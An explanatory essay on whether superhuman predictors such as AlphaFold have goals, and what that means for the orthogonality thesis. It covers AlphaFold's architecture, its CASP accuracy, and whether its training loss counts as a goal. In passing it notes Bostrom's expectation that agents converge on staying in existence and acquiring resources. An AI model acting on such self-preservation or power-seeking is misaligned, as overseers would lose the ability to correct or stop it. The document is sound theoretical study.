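# Whether superhuman predictors such as AlphaFold have goals, and what they show about the orthogonality thesis

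## What does the orthogonality thesis claim, and about which systems?

The orthogonality thesis, a claim in the philosophy of artificial intelligence (AI), holds that a system's intelligence and its ultimate aims can vary more or less independently. A very intelligent machine could in principle aim at human welfare, at making paperclips, or at working out the digits of pi. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the thesis its name and standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will*. The thesis matters mostly because, if it is true, nobody can count on a machine clever enough to be dangerous also being wise enough to be good, which many people find natural to assume.

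Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the company's plan for dealing with severe risks from AI, counts AlphaFold as superhuman at this task because its predictions are more accurate than those of the most capable scientists. Yet AlphaFold does not seem to have goals. Someone enters a sequence, and the system returns a structure and does nothing more. One could take this as a demonstration that a system can be intelligent without having goals, or as a sign that the orthogonality thesis mistakenly assumes that anything intelligent must have them. Or AlphaFold may fall outside the thesis's scope. *Math for AI safety* (2026) says the old habit of denying that software has goals is right for calculators and compilers but less apt for AI agents. AlphaFold does not obviously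 belong with either group, so how it bears on the thesis depends on what exactly Bostrom and his successors claimed, and about which systems.

### Final goals and the wording of the thesis

The orthogonality thesis concerns only final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, and not instrumental goals, which it pursues as a means to something else. The same activity can be either. *Orthogonality*, a page in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of two neighbours who learn carpentry, one because she needs a table and the other because he enjoys the work. Carpentry is a final goal only for the second. Bostrom's view of instrumental goals is nearly the opposite of the thesis, since he expects agents with very different final goals to converge on similar means, such as staying in existence and acquiring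 resources.

Bostrom writes that "intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." He explains this to mean that an agent with "more or less any level of intelligence" could, in principle, have "more or less any final goal". He pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and motivation on the other, where each point represents a logically possible artificial agent.

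Bostrom allows for some exceptions. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory to hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that could modify itself and urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. This is why he includes "more or less" in the thesis. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) take the phrase as a sign that the thesis describes what one should typically expect to be possible and is not an infallible principle.

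Bostrom's thesis makes no claim about correlation, although "orthogonal" often means "uncorrelated" in technical use. In a footnote, he limits the thesis to what is logically possible and adds that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might be very hard in practice, even for people who knew how to build the intelligence. Nearly all combinations of intelligence and final goals could be possible even if nearly all the machines anyone ever builds have similar levels of intelligence and similar goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) keeps to this modest reading, that being very capable does not guarantee that a system has any particular final goal.

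Critics sometimes attack a broader claim than Bostrom's. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) dismisses a paperclip-making superintelligence as highly unrealistic because the scenario assumes "an absolute separation" between intelligence and values. The paper argues that the two developed together in living things, since what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive. That may well be true of organisms, but it would count against Bostrom's claim only with a further argument, either that no possible agent could have arisen another way or that none could combine the same intelligence with different values.

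### Prediction as one part of intelligence

Whether AlphaFold has a place on the graph depends partly on what the intelligence axis measures. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This definition does not require an intelligent agent to have sensible ends. He borrows an illustration from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a future Tuesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no stand on that, and observes only that the man could be excellent at working out how to get what he does care about, which would make him intelligent in the sense the thesis requires.

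Prediction is only one of the abilities in this definition. Predicting is estimating what is true or what will happen, planning is putting together a course of action, and means-ends reasoning is finding what would bring about a given end. A weather model predicts rain, but a person has to decide whether to cancel an outdoor event. It is easy to imagine a predictor that has no end at all, but much harder to imagine a system that reasons from ends to means without in some sense having an end, even if a user supplied it a moment earlier.

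Bostrom does not use "intelligence" entirely consistently. A page before his three-part definition, he roughly equates it with "the capacity for instrumental reasoning", which on its face covers only means-ends reasoning. By that wording, a pure predictor would score close to zero however accurate it was. By the three-part definition, it has one component of intelligence. AlphaFold has that component to a superhuman degree, but only for a single kind of question, so it also falls short of the definition's phrase "in general". *From AGI to ASI* (2026) similarly reserves the term "artificial superintelligence" for systems with superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks of human interest, and names AlphaFold among the systems this excludes. AlphaFold is still relevant to the thesis, which covers every level of intelligence, but being a "superhuman predictor" does not by itself place a system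 high on Bostrom's intelligence axis.

The philosopher Stuart Armstrong, who worked at the same Oxford institute as Bostrom, ties the two axes, intelligence and goals, more closely together than Bostrom does. In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), Armstrong prefers to speak of efficiency rather than intelligence, and he judges an agent by whether it can effectively achieve its goals in general situations. He concedes in a footnote to his definition of AI that this assumes the system has goals, and he offers an informal test for that. A system without goals can still have part of what makes up intelligence on Bostrom's fuller definition, but on Armstrong's it has no position on either axis, because efficiency is measured against goals.

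### Possible agents

Bostrom's sentence is about "possible agents", which vary along the two axes. It does not say that every intelligent system has a final goal, or that every computer program belongs on the graph. An agent is, roughly, a system that selects its outputs for what they bring about, and some recent work makes having a goal part of the definition. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) grades agents by the complexity of their goals on a scale that starts at zero, and its entry for zero explains that an entity without a goal is not an agent. On that definition, "no goal" is not a value on Bostrom's goal axis, so if AlphaFold has no goal, it does not belong on the graph.

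Bostrom remarks in passing that for an agent to "have" a set of motivations, the set may need to be "functionally integrated with the agent's decision-processes". For example, a chess program's source file might contain a table of values for the pieces. The table functions partly as a goal if the routine that picks moves uses it to prefer moves that win valuable pieces, but not if no routine ever reads it. Bostrom offers the remark as a reason why very simple systems might be unable to hold complex goals. It also suggests asking of any trained system whether it has a process that decides between options, and whether the supposed goal makes a difference to that process.

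The other remark supports a broader reading of which systems the thesis covers. It comes up in a discussion of David Hume, who held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, an obvious objection to the thesis fails, namely that enough intelligence would bring certain beliefs about the good, and that those beliefs would motivate the machine. Bostrom does not want to rest the thesis on Hume, so he lists ways it could hold even if Hume was wrong. A standing desire might outweigh whatever the beliefs recommend, or great intelligence might not require having the motivating beliefs. He also considers a system so alien that it contains nothing clearly corresponding to human beliefs and desires, and suggests that "optimization process" might be a more neutral name for it. Such a system would still support the thesis if its builders could make it motivated to pursue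 any given final goal.

So the absence of anything like human desire inside AlphaFold doesn't rule out its having a goal. In that remark, Bostrom doesn't require a system to have recognisable desires, but he still requires it to pursue a goal. He leaves open what pursuing a goal would mean for something so unlike a mind.

### Restricted, weak and strong versions

Later defenders tightened the wording, each to address a different worry. Armstrong concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally, and he excludes two kinds of goals. The first kind refers to the agent's own intelligence. An agent that aimed to be much less efficient could start out clever but would not remain so, and it is hard to see how it would have become clever. The second kind is too unwieldy to use. An agent that needed twenty years each time it checked its goal could hardly function as an intelligent being. Armstrong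 also drops the suggestion of movement in "freely vary" and treats the thesis as a claim about which agents could exist, not about whether a given agent could change goals as it grew smarter. Because any agent can be made less intelligent, he needs to defend the thesis only for high intelligence. With the two exclusions, his restricted thesis is that "high-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals".

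"Can exist" is still ambiguous, and Armstrong separates agents that could exist in theory from agents that people could build. His direct arguments for the theoretical case include one based on AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises whatever reward signal it receives and that no real computer could run. Any measurable goal can supply that signal, so the same design can pursue any of them. For agents that people could build, he admits that his arguments are not proof and defends a weaker conclusion, that high intelligence places extremely little constraint on an agent's final goals. One of these arguments involves attaching a question-answering superintelligence to a less intelligent agent.

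Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and long-standing advocate of the thesis, distinguishes a weak form from a strong one in *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference page last updated in 2025. According to the weak form, for any tractable goal, meaning one that an intelligent being could work out how to achieve, there is a possible agent that pursues it. The strong form adds that this agent need not be twisted, inefficient or defective in its self-understanding, so any difficulty comes from the goal itself. Yudkowsky is more concerned with whether pursuing a goal requires such defects in an agent than with how odd the goal is.

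He explains the strong form with a story about aliens who offer humanity a fortune for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out which policies yield the most paperclips, and they would remember to eat in the meantime and do as much science as the project needed. A machine that wants paperclips for their own sake has to answer the same questions, so there is no reason for it to be worse at answering them. The strong form would be false if, say, a paperclip-lover could keep its goal only through a mental block that stopped it from noticing how pointless the goal was and also made it a worse engineer. That discovery would not refute the weak form. An intractable goal, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, is no objection to either form, since nobody could achieve it for pay either.

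The labels "strong" and "weak" are not standard. Miller and colleagues use them for two versions of the thesis that differ over the agent's environment. In their strong version, nearly any pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in every environment, while in their weak version, nearly any pairing is possible in at least one. They imagine an AI that starts out caring only about paperclips but, among powerful rivals, rewrites its own goals to make itself trustworthy. They count this as a counterexample to their strong version, because how far the AI changes its goals depends on its intelligence, but they concede that it does not contradict their weak version. It does not contradict Yudkowsky's weak form either, because that form requires only one suitable agent somewhere in the space of designs.

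### The claim with its quantifiers

Most of these differences show up clearly once the claim is written out with its quantifiers, the words "every" and "some". Let *L* be the set of levels of intelligence, *G* the set of final goals (less Armstrong's exclusions) and *A* the set of possible agents. Then:

The orthogonality thesis claims that for nearly every combination of an intelligence level and a final goal, there is a possible agent that has both.

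The orthogonality thesis claims that for nearly every pair of a goal and a level of intelligence, some possible agent has both. It does not claim that every agent could take on every goal. Yudkowsky writes that "there exists at least one possible agent such that" the combination holds, over the whole space of designs. He also describes a design that can't accept every goal. A computable relative of AIXI can care only about its own sensory data, such as a reward signal, so it would be hard to make it care about producing diamonds in the world. Another architecture may not have this limitation.

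The page from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reaches the same form of the thesis through a different argument. It claims that for every mind that could calculate how to produce large numbers of tiny titanium cubes if someone paid it enough, there is some other possible mind in which those calculations lead directly to action. The argument starts from an ability that one mind has, even if that mind doesn't want cubes, and infers that a second mind with a new final goal is possible.

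"Nearly every" is the vaguest part of the formula, since there are infinitely many possible goals and no agreed way to measure what share of them a list of exceptions takes up. This matters less in practice than it might seem, because rival positions usually rule out many goals. Armstrong describes two such positions about superintelligences designed by humans. "Incompleteness" is the view that large categories of goals are out of reach, and "convergence" is the view that all such machines would end up with one of a small set of goals. Incompleteness is enough to contradict his thesis, but a single impossible pairing of intelligence level and goal is not, because "more or less" allows for a few exceptions.

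A single agent does little to establish the formula as a whole, because it shows only that one level of intelligence ℓ can be combined with one goal g. But it can refute a universal claim about intelligent agents. For example, one highly intelligent agent that does not value all sentient life would refute the claim that every highly intelligent agent must come to do so.

### What an existence proof is

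An existence proof shows that something of a certain kind exists. The simplest way to do this is to give an example, which logicians call a witness. For instance, we can prove that some prime number is even by pointing to 2. Mathematicians also accept existence proofs that give no example, but people who appeal to AlphaFold have the simple kind in mind. They point to AlphaFold to show that systems of its kind are possible.

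Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* uses AlphaFold in the same way for a different purpose, to defend the assumption that AI will not stop improving when it reaches human level. The paper begins by listing tasks on which machines already far exceed human ability. By 2024 the best chess program had a rating of 3643, against a human record of 2882. The list also includes AlphaFold, and the paper treats these cases as a "proof of concept" that human ability is not a meaningful ceiling on some tasks. This argument about performance is sound, and it does not depend on whether AlphaFold has a goal.

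An actual case is better evidence of what is possible than an imagined one, because whatever is actual is possible. Most philosophers accept this principle, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality*. Imagination is less reliable because it can leave out the detail that makes a thing impossible. Someone who knows no chemistry can picture a lump of gold and suppose that its atoms have 78 protons, but on the usual view nothing with 78 protons could be gold. Much of the original case for orthogonality has this weakness. Bostrom writes that one can "easily conceive" of an AI whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, but a sceptic may reply that he has imagined the goal and something called an "AI" without the mechanism that would give the AI that goal.

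Yudkowsky partly answers the sceptic by counting possible minds. If it takes a million bits to specify a mind, there are 2 to the power of a million candidates, and the claim that some mind has a given property has that many chances to be true. He acknowledges that this argument would work equally well for any property. It also fails if the property is impossible, however many candidates there are. A working machine would remove that doubt, but only for its own combination of intelligence and goals. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry cautions, what is actual is an insufficient guide to what is merely possible.

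A real example proves that something is possible only if the example is described correctly. AlphaFold exists, so a machine that does what AlphaFold does is possible. But an example that supports the orthogonality thesis must have both a level of intelligence and a final goal. Any doubt about whether AlphaFold has a final goal is therefore also a doubt about using it to prove the thesis, and AlphaFold's existence does not reduce that doubt.

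## How does AlphaFold predict a protein's structure, and how good is it?

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, and that shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape of one protein in a laboratory can take months or years. By 2021, experimenters had found the shapes of around 100,000 proteins, out of billions with known amino acid sequences.

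Google DeepMind has given the name AlphaFold to three quite different systems. In the 2018 version, a neural network predicted the distances between pairs of amino acids, and a separate procedure then adjusted a model of the protein step by step to fit those distances as closely as possible. Senior et al. (2020) describe this procedure as gradient descent on a "potential", a score that is lower for better-fitting shapes, so this version explicitly minimised a score every time it ran. AlphaFold 2, the version that made the name famous, dropped that procedure. Its network outputs the positions of the atoms directly, as Jumper et al. (2021) explain in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*.

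### From sequence to structure

For example, ORF8, a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, has 106 amino acids, so the user's input is a string of 106 letters. Before the network runs, ordinary search programs look for related proteins from other organisms in large databases, one of which covers more than two billion sequences. They line up the related proteins in a table with one row per protein, called a multiple sequence alignment. The alignment is useful because when two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often goes with a compensating change in the other. Positions that vary together across many species are therefore probably close together in space. AlphaFold can also use the structure of a related protein if experimenters have already solved it.

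The first main part of the network, the Evoformer, works on two tables. One starts as the alignment. The other has an entry for every pair of amino acids (106 × 106 for ORF8) and comes to encode how each pair is related in space. The Evoformer has 48 blocks, which run one after another, and each block uses each table to update the other. Many of the updates involve three amino acids at a time, because their distances have to be consistent. If A is 5 ångströms from B and B is 5 ångströms from C, then A and C cannot be 20 ångströms apart. (An ångström, written Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre.)

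The second part, the structure module, turns these tables into positions. It treats each amino acid as a small rigid triangle that can move and rotate independently. All the triangles start at the same point, facing the same way, and eight blocks with shared weights then move them into place, according to *AlphaFold2 and its applications in the fields of biology and medicine*. While it works, the module often breaks the links that join neighbouring amino acids in a real protein, so it can adjust every part at once.

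The system then feeds its results back into the same network and runs it again, which its designers call recycling. To see how a structure develops over four passes, they froze the main network and trained a separate structure module to read off a shape after each of the 48 blocks in each pass, which gave 192 snapshots per protein. For a protein called LmrP, the final structure appeared within the first few layers. For ORF8, the structure changed several times and took nearly the full depth of the network to settle. Jumper and colleagues say that the network "searches" in such cases. This fits the snapshots, but they would look much the same if each layer somewhat improved the last one's estimate without comparing alternatives.

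Along with the coordinates, AlphaFold 2 gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, which estimates how well the distances around that amino acid will match an experimental structure. Across 10,795 protein chains that were newer than the training data, Jumper and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between predicted and actual accuracy. They run five trained versions of the network on each protein and keep the prediction with the highest confidence. A conventional physics program can then relieve small strains in the structure by gradient descent, which makes the chemistry more realistic but does not improve measured accuracy. The pipeline therefore includes a selection step and a minimisation step, but both are outside the network and neither uses the true structure.

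### Training and inference

Nothing measures how wrong AlphaFold's output is except during training. The engineers give the network a protein whose structure they already know, and a loss function compares the output with that structure, mainly by how far the atoms are from their correct positions. An algorithm then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss. AlphaFold 2 trained on experimental structures released by the end of April 2018, and training took about eleven days.

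An initial network predicted structures for 355,993 sequences, and the final network drew 75% of its training examples from these predictions and 25% from experiments. Adding the predictions improved accuracy on real proteins considerably, but it meant that for most examples the training loss measured distance from another network's estimate, not from the true structure.

At inference, when a biologist submits a new sequence, AlphaFold's weights are fixed and it has no true structure to compare its prediction with. The software can compute losses as an option, but this requires knowing the true structure, according to the documentation for SymDesign's *monomer*, a module adapted from DeepMind's code. Because the weights don't change between proteins, predicting the structure of ORF8 does not improve the next prediction.

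Recycling feeds output from the Evoformer and the structure module back into the network, but it doesn't include any measurement of how far the predicted structure is from the real protein. A thermostat, by contrast, turns on the heating and gets a sensor reading of how warm the room has become. If AlphaFold's first pass puts part of the chain in the wrong place, the second pass receives the misplaced part along with the evolutionary data. It may well improve the structure, because the misplaced part may not fit the data. The network computes its confidence score from its own internal activity, so the score is a second prediction, about how accurate the first one is.

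### AlphaFold 3

*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, by Abramson, Adler and colleagues, introduced AlphaFold 3 in 2024. This version predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules such as drugs. *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3* explains that it replaces the Evoformer with a simpler module called the Pairformer. *Review of AlphaFold 3* describes how it produces structures by diffusion, starting with a random cloud of atoms and moving them over many steps towards a finished structure. Engineers train diffusion models by adding random noise to known examples and having the network recover the originals. When the trained system runs on a new molecule, it starts from noise alone, so it has no more access to the true structure than AlphaFold 2 does.

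### How accurate the predictions are

The main test of structure prediction is the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), which has taken place every two years since 1994. The organisers collect protein sequences for research groups to work from. Laboratories have worked out these proteins' structures, or are about to, but have not made them public. The groups submit predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the experimental results.

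AlphaFold 2 won the 2020 round, CASP14, by a wide margin. Its median error on 87 protein domains (parts of proteins that fold as units) was 0.96 Å, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method. AlphaFold's median error was therefore less than the width of a carbon atom, which is about 1.4 Å. To calculate the error for one domain, an assessor lays the predicted backbone over the experimental one and measures the distance between the two positions of each amino acid's central carbon atom. After leaving out the worst 5%, the assessor squares the distances, averages them and takes the square root.

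CASP's own main score is GDT_TS, which runs from 0 to 100. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* defines it as the average of four percentages:

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

P₁ is the percentage of central carbon atoms within 1 Å of their experimental positions, P₂ the percentage within 2 Å, and so on. A prediction with 70% of its atoms within 1 Å, 90% within 2 Å, 96% within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å scores 89. The median score in CASP14 was above 90, counting only the best prediction that any group made for each target.

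AlphaFold did not simply copy the shapes of similar proteins. *Protein Structure Prediction* breaks the CASP14 results down by difficulty, using a different score with a maximum of 1. On the 23 targets in the hardest category, AlphaFold 2 averaged 0.84 and the next best group 0.61. Jumper and colleagues also tested it on 3,144 whole protein chains that experimenters solved after the training cut-off and that had no close relative in the training set. The median error was 1.46 Å, which is worse than at CASP, but whole chains are harder because a system can get every domain right and still misplace the domains relative to each other.

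The latest round with a published assessment is CASP16, held in 2024. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, report almost no further gain on single proteins. They think most predictions already match experiment about as closely as experimental uncertainty allows. Most groups built on some version of AlphaFold, and a few did slightly better than AlphaFold 3, which was only modestly better than AlphaFold 2. Large proteins were still difficult. On 21 targets or parts of targets, no group reached a GDT_TS of 90, and all but three of these came from proteins of at least 500 amino acids.

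Performance was much less impressive outside single proteins. According to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half the targets to high accuracy for complexes of several proteins. Predictions for RNA were poor unless a similar structure was already available, and deep learning did no better than older methods. Kryshtafovych and colleagues suspect the main reason is a shortage of RNA structures to train on. Many proteins also switch between several shapes. Of ten targets with distinct alternative shapes, the assessors counted five as partial successes, and groups accurately predicted a previously unknown shape in only one case.

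The organisers planned the next round around these weaknesses. CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques* (2026) describes a "performance plateau" and requests difficult targets such as antibodies bound to their targets, RNA and very large proteins. The early news from CASP17 comes from competitors. 毛 and 杨 (2026) reported in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a 30 November article for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that a team from Nankai University and the national supercomputing centre in Tianjin had won several categories. Its system runs several prediction programs in parallel and picks the best of the candidate structures. First place shows only that the team beat the other entrants. It will be clearer how far the field has moved past the plateau once the assessors publish.

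### What "superhuman" means for AlphaFold

A chess program is superhuman because it beats people at a game that people play. Nobody predicts a protein's structure just by reading its sequence, so AlphaFold's human rivals were scientists using their own computer programs. CASP separates automatic servers from "human" groups, whose members can step in and use their judgement. DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in CASP14 as a human group, so a team of people with AlphaFold beat other teams of people with older software. By CASP16, human help mattered less, and the best single entrant on individual proteins was an automatic server that used AlphaFold methods.

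CASP treats structures determined by laboratory experiments as correct, so its scores cannot show that a predictor is more accurate than experiment. A prediction that corrected a mistake in an experimental structure would lose points. Other evidence suggests that predictions are occasionally more accurate, at least in detail. In CASP16, an assessor compared predicted and experimental structures with the underlying microscope data and suggested possible improvements to three of the experimental structures. DeepMind (2021) nonetheless cautions that AlphaFold's structures are predictions and will sometimes be wrong.

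AlphaFold's main advantage over laboratory experiments is speed. AlphaFold 2 needs about a minute on one graphics processor for a protein of 384 amino acids, not counting the database search. EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* now holds over 260 million predictions, far more than experimenters could check. It is fair to call AlphaFold superhuman at predicting the structure of a single protein from its sequence, because scientists' predictions without it were much less accurate and experiments are much slower.

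### Physics or memorised patterns

AlphaFold may be so accurate because it has learned the physics of folding. There is some evidence that it has at least learned more than a list of examples. It does well on folds that were not in its training data, and it places hydrogen bonds correctly although nobody gave it a rule for scoring them. *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold* found that, even without evolutionary data, it can also judge candidate structures made by other programs.

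AlphaFold 2 normally depends heavily on evolutionary data. Its accuracy drops substantially when the alignment has fewer than about 30 related sequences. When the designers removed two large sequence databases and ran the CASP14 proteins again, the average GDT_TS fell by 6.1 points. Most proteins' scores changed little, but a few fell by more than 20 points.

Jumper and colleagues say they trained AlphaFold to produce the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimental structures. That structure can differ from the one a chain would take by itself. For example, some proteins fold only around a haem group, an iron-containing molecule that AlphaFold 2 does not model. An accurate physical simulation of such a chain without its haem should leave it unfolded, but AlphaFold can predict the folded shape because these proteins appear folded in the archive.

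*Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* describes tests of the newer systems, which predict the structure of a protein and a small molecule together. The tests altered either the amino acids in a protein's binding pocket or the molecule that normally sits there. Some changes should have made binding clearly unfavourable, because the molecule no longer fitted or the electrical charges were wrong. The models adapted somewhat, but they were consistently biased towards leaving the molecule where it was, as one would expect if they had learned which molecules go in which pockets without fully learning the physics of binding.

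Boltz-2 is a similar system that also estimates how strongly molecules bind. *Early-Enrichment Hit Discovery via Reversible-Work c(t) Estimation in Metadynamics (CTMD)* tested how well it could distinguish molecules that bind to a protein from those that do not. For one protein, JAK2, the top fifth of its ranking contained about four times as many real binders as a random fifth would. For another, AmpC, it did worse than an ordinary docking program, which tries out positions for the molecule and scores the fit. Boltz-2 tended to do better when the binders were more similar to molecules in its training data. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with the results of the experiments on altered pockets.

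Neither result shows that AlphaFold 2 merely memorised protein structures. Both concern small molecules binding to proteins, where there is less data to learn from, and memory alone can't easily explain AlphaFold 2's accuracy on new folds. Its predicted structures can also be useful in work it was not trained for. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* describes earlier searches for new binding molecules in which AlphaFold 2's structures led to about as many good candidates as experimental structures did. Most likely, AlphaFold has learned patterns, some of which reflect the physics, that hold across a great many natural proteins but become less reliable on questions further from its training examples.

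## Is the loss function AlphaFold was trained on its goal?

People who explain machine learning often describe a loss function as a goal. In an AlphaFold course, the Belgian research institute VIB says that a neural network changes its parameters during training "with a certain goal in mind", which the loss function typically represents. Boge, in *The Epistemic Alignment Problem of Machine Learning*, likewise treats the loss function as specifying the objective people put into a machine. If AlphaFold itself pursued that objective, it would belong on Bostrom's graph as a system with great skill at one kind of prediction and the final goal of making its loss small.

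AlphaFold does not pursue its loss. The loss is a number that a training program computes to change the network's weights, and the finished network does not use it. Whether training gave the network some other objective is less clear, but some evidence suggests that it at least learned a way of scoring structures.

### The loss for AlphaFold 2

The main part of the loss is the frame-aligned point error, or FAPE. A simpler score would measure how far each atom is from its correct position in space, but then a perfect prediction that happened to face the other way would score badly. FAPE avoids this by comparing the two structures from the position of each amino acid in turn. The position and orientation of an amino acid's rigid triangle together make up its frame. For each frame, the training program works out where every atom lies relative to it, first in the predicted structure and then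 in the true one. The error for frame *i* and atom *j* is the distance between the two results:

dᵢⱼ = ‖Tᵢ⁻¹xⱼ − Sᵢ⁻¹yⱼ‖

Here xⱼ and yⱼ are the predicted and true positions of the atom, and Tᵢ and Sᵢ are the predicted and true frames. The inverse (⁻¹) converts a position in space into a position relative to the frame. Hayduk (2026), in *The Annotated AlphaFold2*, a walkthrough of the system with working code, gives the remaining steps. The program caps each error at 10 Å, divides it by 10 Å and averages over all pairs of frames and atoms:

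FAPE = average of [min(dᵢⱼ, 10 Å) / 10 Å]

If an atom should be 3 Å to the right of a frame and 4 Å above it, but AlphaFold puts it 3 Å to the right and only 1 Å above, the error is 3 Å, which adds 0.3 to the sum before averaging. Errors are capped at 10 Å, so an atom that is 12 Å out adds 1, the same as one that is 25 Å out. Beyond the cap, moving the atom slightly doesn't change the loss, so that pair of frame and atom has no influence on the weights. For the backbone, the engineers lift the cap in 10% of training batches, so large errors sometimes influence the weights. FAPE also penalises mirror images, which a score based only on distances between atoms could not detect. Jumper and colleagues say FAPE is the main reason AlphaFold gets the handedness of proteins right.

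The full loss is a weighted sum of FAPE and several other terms. Hayduk takes the weights from the technical supplement to the AlphaFold 2 paper:

| Term | Weight | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Final FAPE | 0.5 | Misplaced atoms in the finished structure |
| Auxiliary structure loss | 0.5 | Backbone errors after each of the structure module's eight steps, and wrong bond-rotation angles |
| Distance loss | 0.3 | Wrong estimates of the distances between amino acids |
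| Masked alignment loss | 2.0 | Wrong guesses at letters hidden in the alignment |
| Confidence loss | 0.01 | Wrong estimates of the structure's own accuracy |
| Violation loss (fine-tuning only) | 1.0 | Impossible bond lengths and angles, and overlapping atoms |
| Resolved-atom loss (fine-tuning only) | 0.01 | Wrong guesses about which atoms experimenters managed to locate |
| Aligned-error loss (fine-tuning only) | 0.1 | Wrong estimates of the errors between pairs of amino acids |

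The loss would be a strange goal. Its largest weight is on guessing hidden letters in the alignment, although the terms vary in size, so the weights alone don't show how much each one contributes. Biologists don't ask AlphaFold for those letters, and Hayduk lists that output as used only in training. The engineers included it because it makes the network learn how related sequences vary together. Similarly, the 10 Å cap is there to keep a few badly misplaced atoms from dominating training, not because anyone is indifferent between an error of 12 Å and one of 25 Å. The engineers chose the loss for the network it would produce, and it poorly describes anything they wanted the network to pursue.

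### One training step in numbers

A toy predictor with a single weight shows what the loss does. It estimates the distance between two amino acids, in ångströms, by multiplying an input *x*, perhaps some measurement from the alignment, by a weight *w*. The weight starts at 3. In the first training example, *x* is 2, so the predictor outputs 3 × 2 = 6. The true distance is 10. If the loss is the squared error, it is (6 − 10)² = 16.

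The training program then calculates how fast the loss would change if *w* changed slightly. This slope is 2 × (6 − 10) × 2 = −16, and the minus sign means that a larger *w* would give a smaller loss. The program multiplies the slope by a small number called the learning rate, say 0.05, and subtracts the result from the weight, which becomes 3 − (−0.8) = 3.8. On the same example, the predictor would now output 7.6, with a loss of 5.76. AlphaFold's training adjusts all of the network's weights at once in this way, over millions of examples.

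Now suppose a biologist uses the predictor on a new protein for which *x* is 3. It outputs 3.8 × 3 = 11.4. This calculation doesn't use a true distance or a loss. If someone deleted the loss function from the training program, or reversed its sign, the predictor would still output 11.4. Even during training the predictor did not use the loss, because the program computed the loss after the predictor had produced its output. The program used only the slope of the loss to update the weight, so if the engineers had added 1,000 to the loss, making it 1,016 instead of 16, the new weight would still have been 3.8.

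A different loss could have produced the same predictor. If the loss is the distance between prediction and truth, it starts at 4 and its slope is −2. With a learning rate of 0.4, the weight again moves from 3 to 3.8. The two predictors are identical, though only one was trained on squared error. If a predictor's goal is the loss it was trained on, these identical predictors have different goals. Some philosophers think that a system's history can determine its function, but it would take a further argument to show that having a function means having a goal.

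### Training signals and aims

The best-known argument that a system need not adopt its training signal as a goal is about reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, receives rewards and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to them. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that reward changes an agent's network without necessarily making the agent care about reward. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and would reliably choose reward without the task over the task without reward. In one of his examples, the task is eating pizza. An agent that would give up reward to eat pizza is not a reward optimizer, however much reward it received in training.

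Turner limits his argument to training methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly, without having it predict the results of its actions. The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. This is clearly right for some designs. If an agent predicts the reward for each available action and takes the action with the highest prediction, it uses reward as a target every time it acts. Whether reward is a trained system's target therefore depends on what that particular system computes when it runs.

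Part of Turner's argument applies to AlphaFold, because FAPE also works only by changing weights. Gwern's objection does not, since nobody designed AlphaFold 2's network to estimate the loss for several possible structures and choose the one with the lowest. But Turner's test for a reward optimizer is hard to apply, because there is no loss when AlphaFold runs on a new protein, so it can't choose a low loss over a correct structure. The nearest case is a protein that needs a haem group to fold. AlphaFold can predict the folded shape without the haem, but this doesn't show that it prefers matching the training data to getting the physics right, since a network with weights adjusted to fit archive structures would produce the same output without preferring anything.

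Halberstadt (2021), in *The evaluation function of an AI is not its aim*, makes a similar argument about the language model GPT-3, which is also a predictor. He compares training to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who reproduced, but it gave them a desire for sex, and many of them use birth control. Training, he argues, preserves features of a network that lowered its loss in the past, and this gives no reason to assume that the network cares about the loss. A commenter on the essay suggests that the optimiser is really the combination of the model, its trainer and its training data. This seems right for AlphaFold. The training program measures the error, adjusts the network's weights and repeats until the error stops falling, so if anything there aims at a low loss, it is the whole process rather than the network being adjusted.

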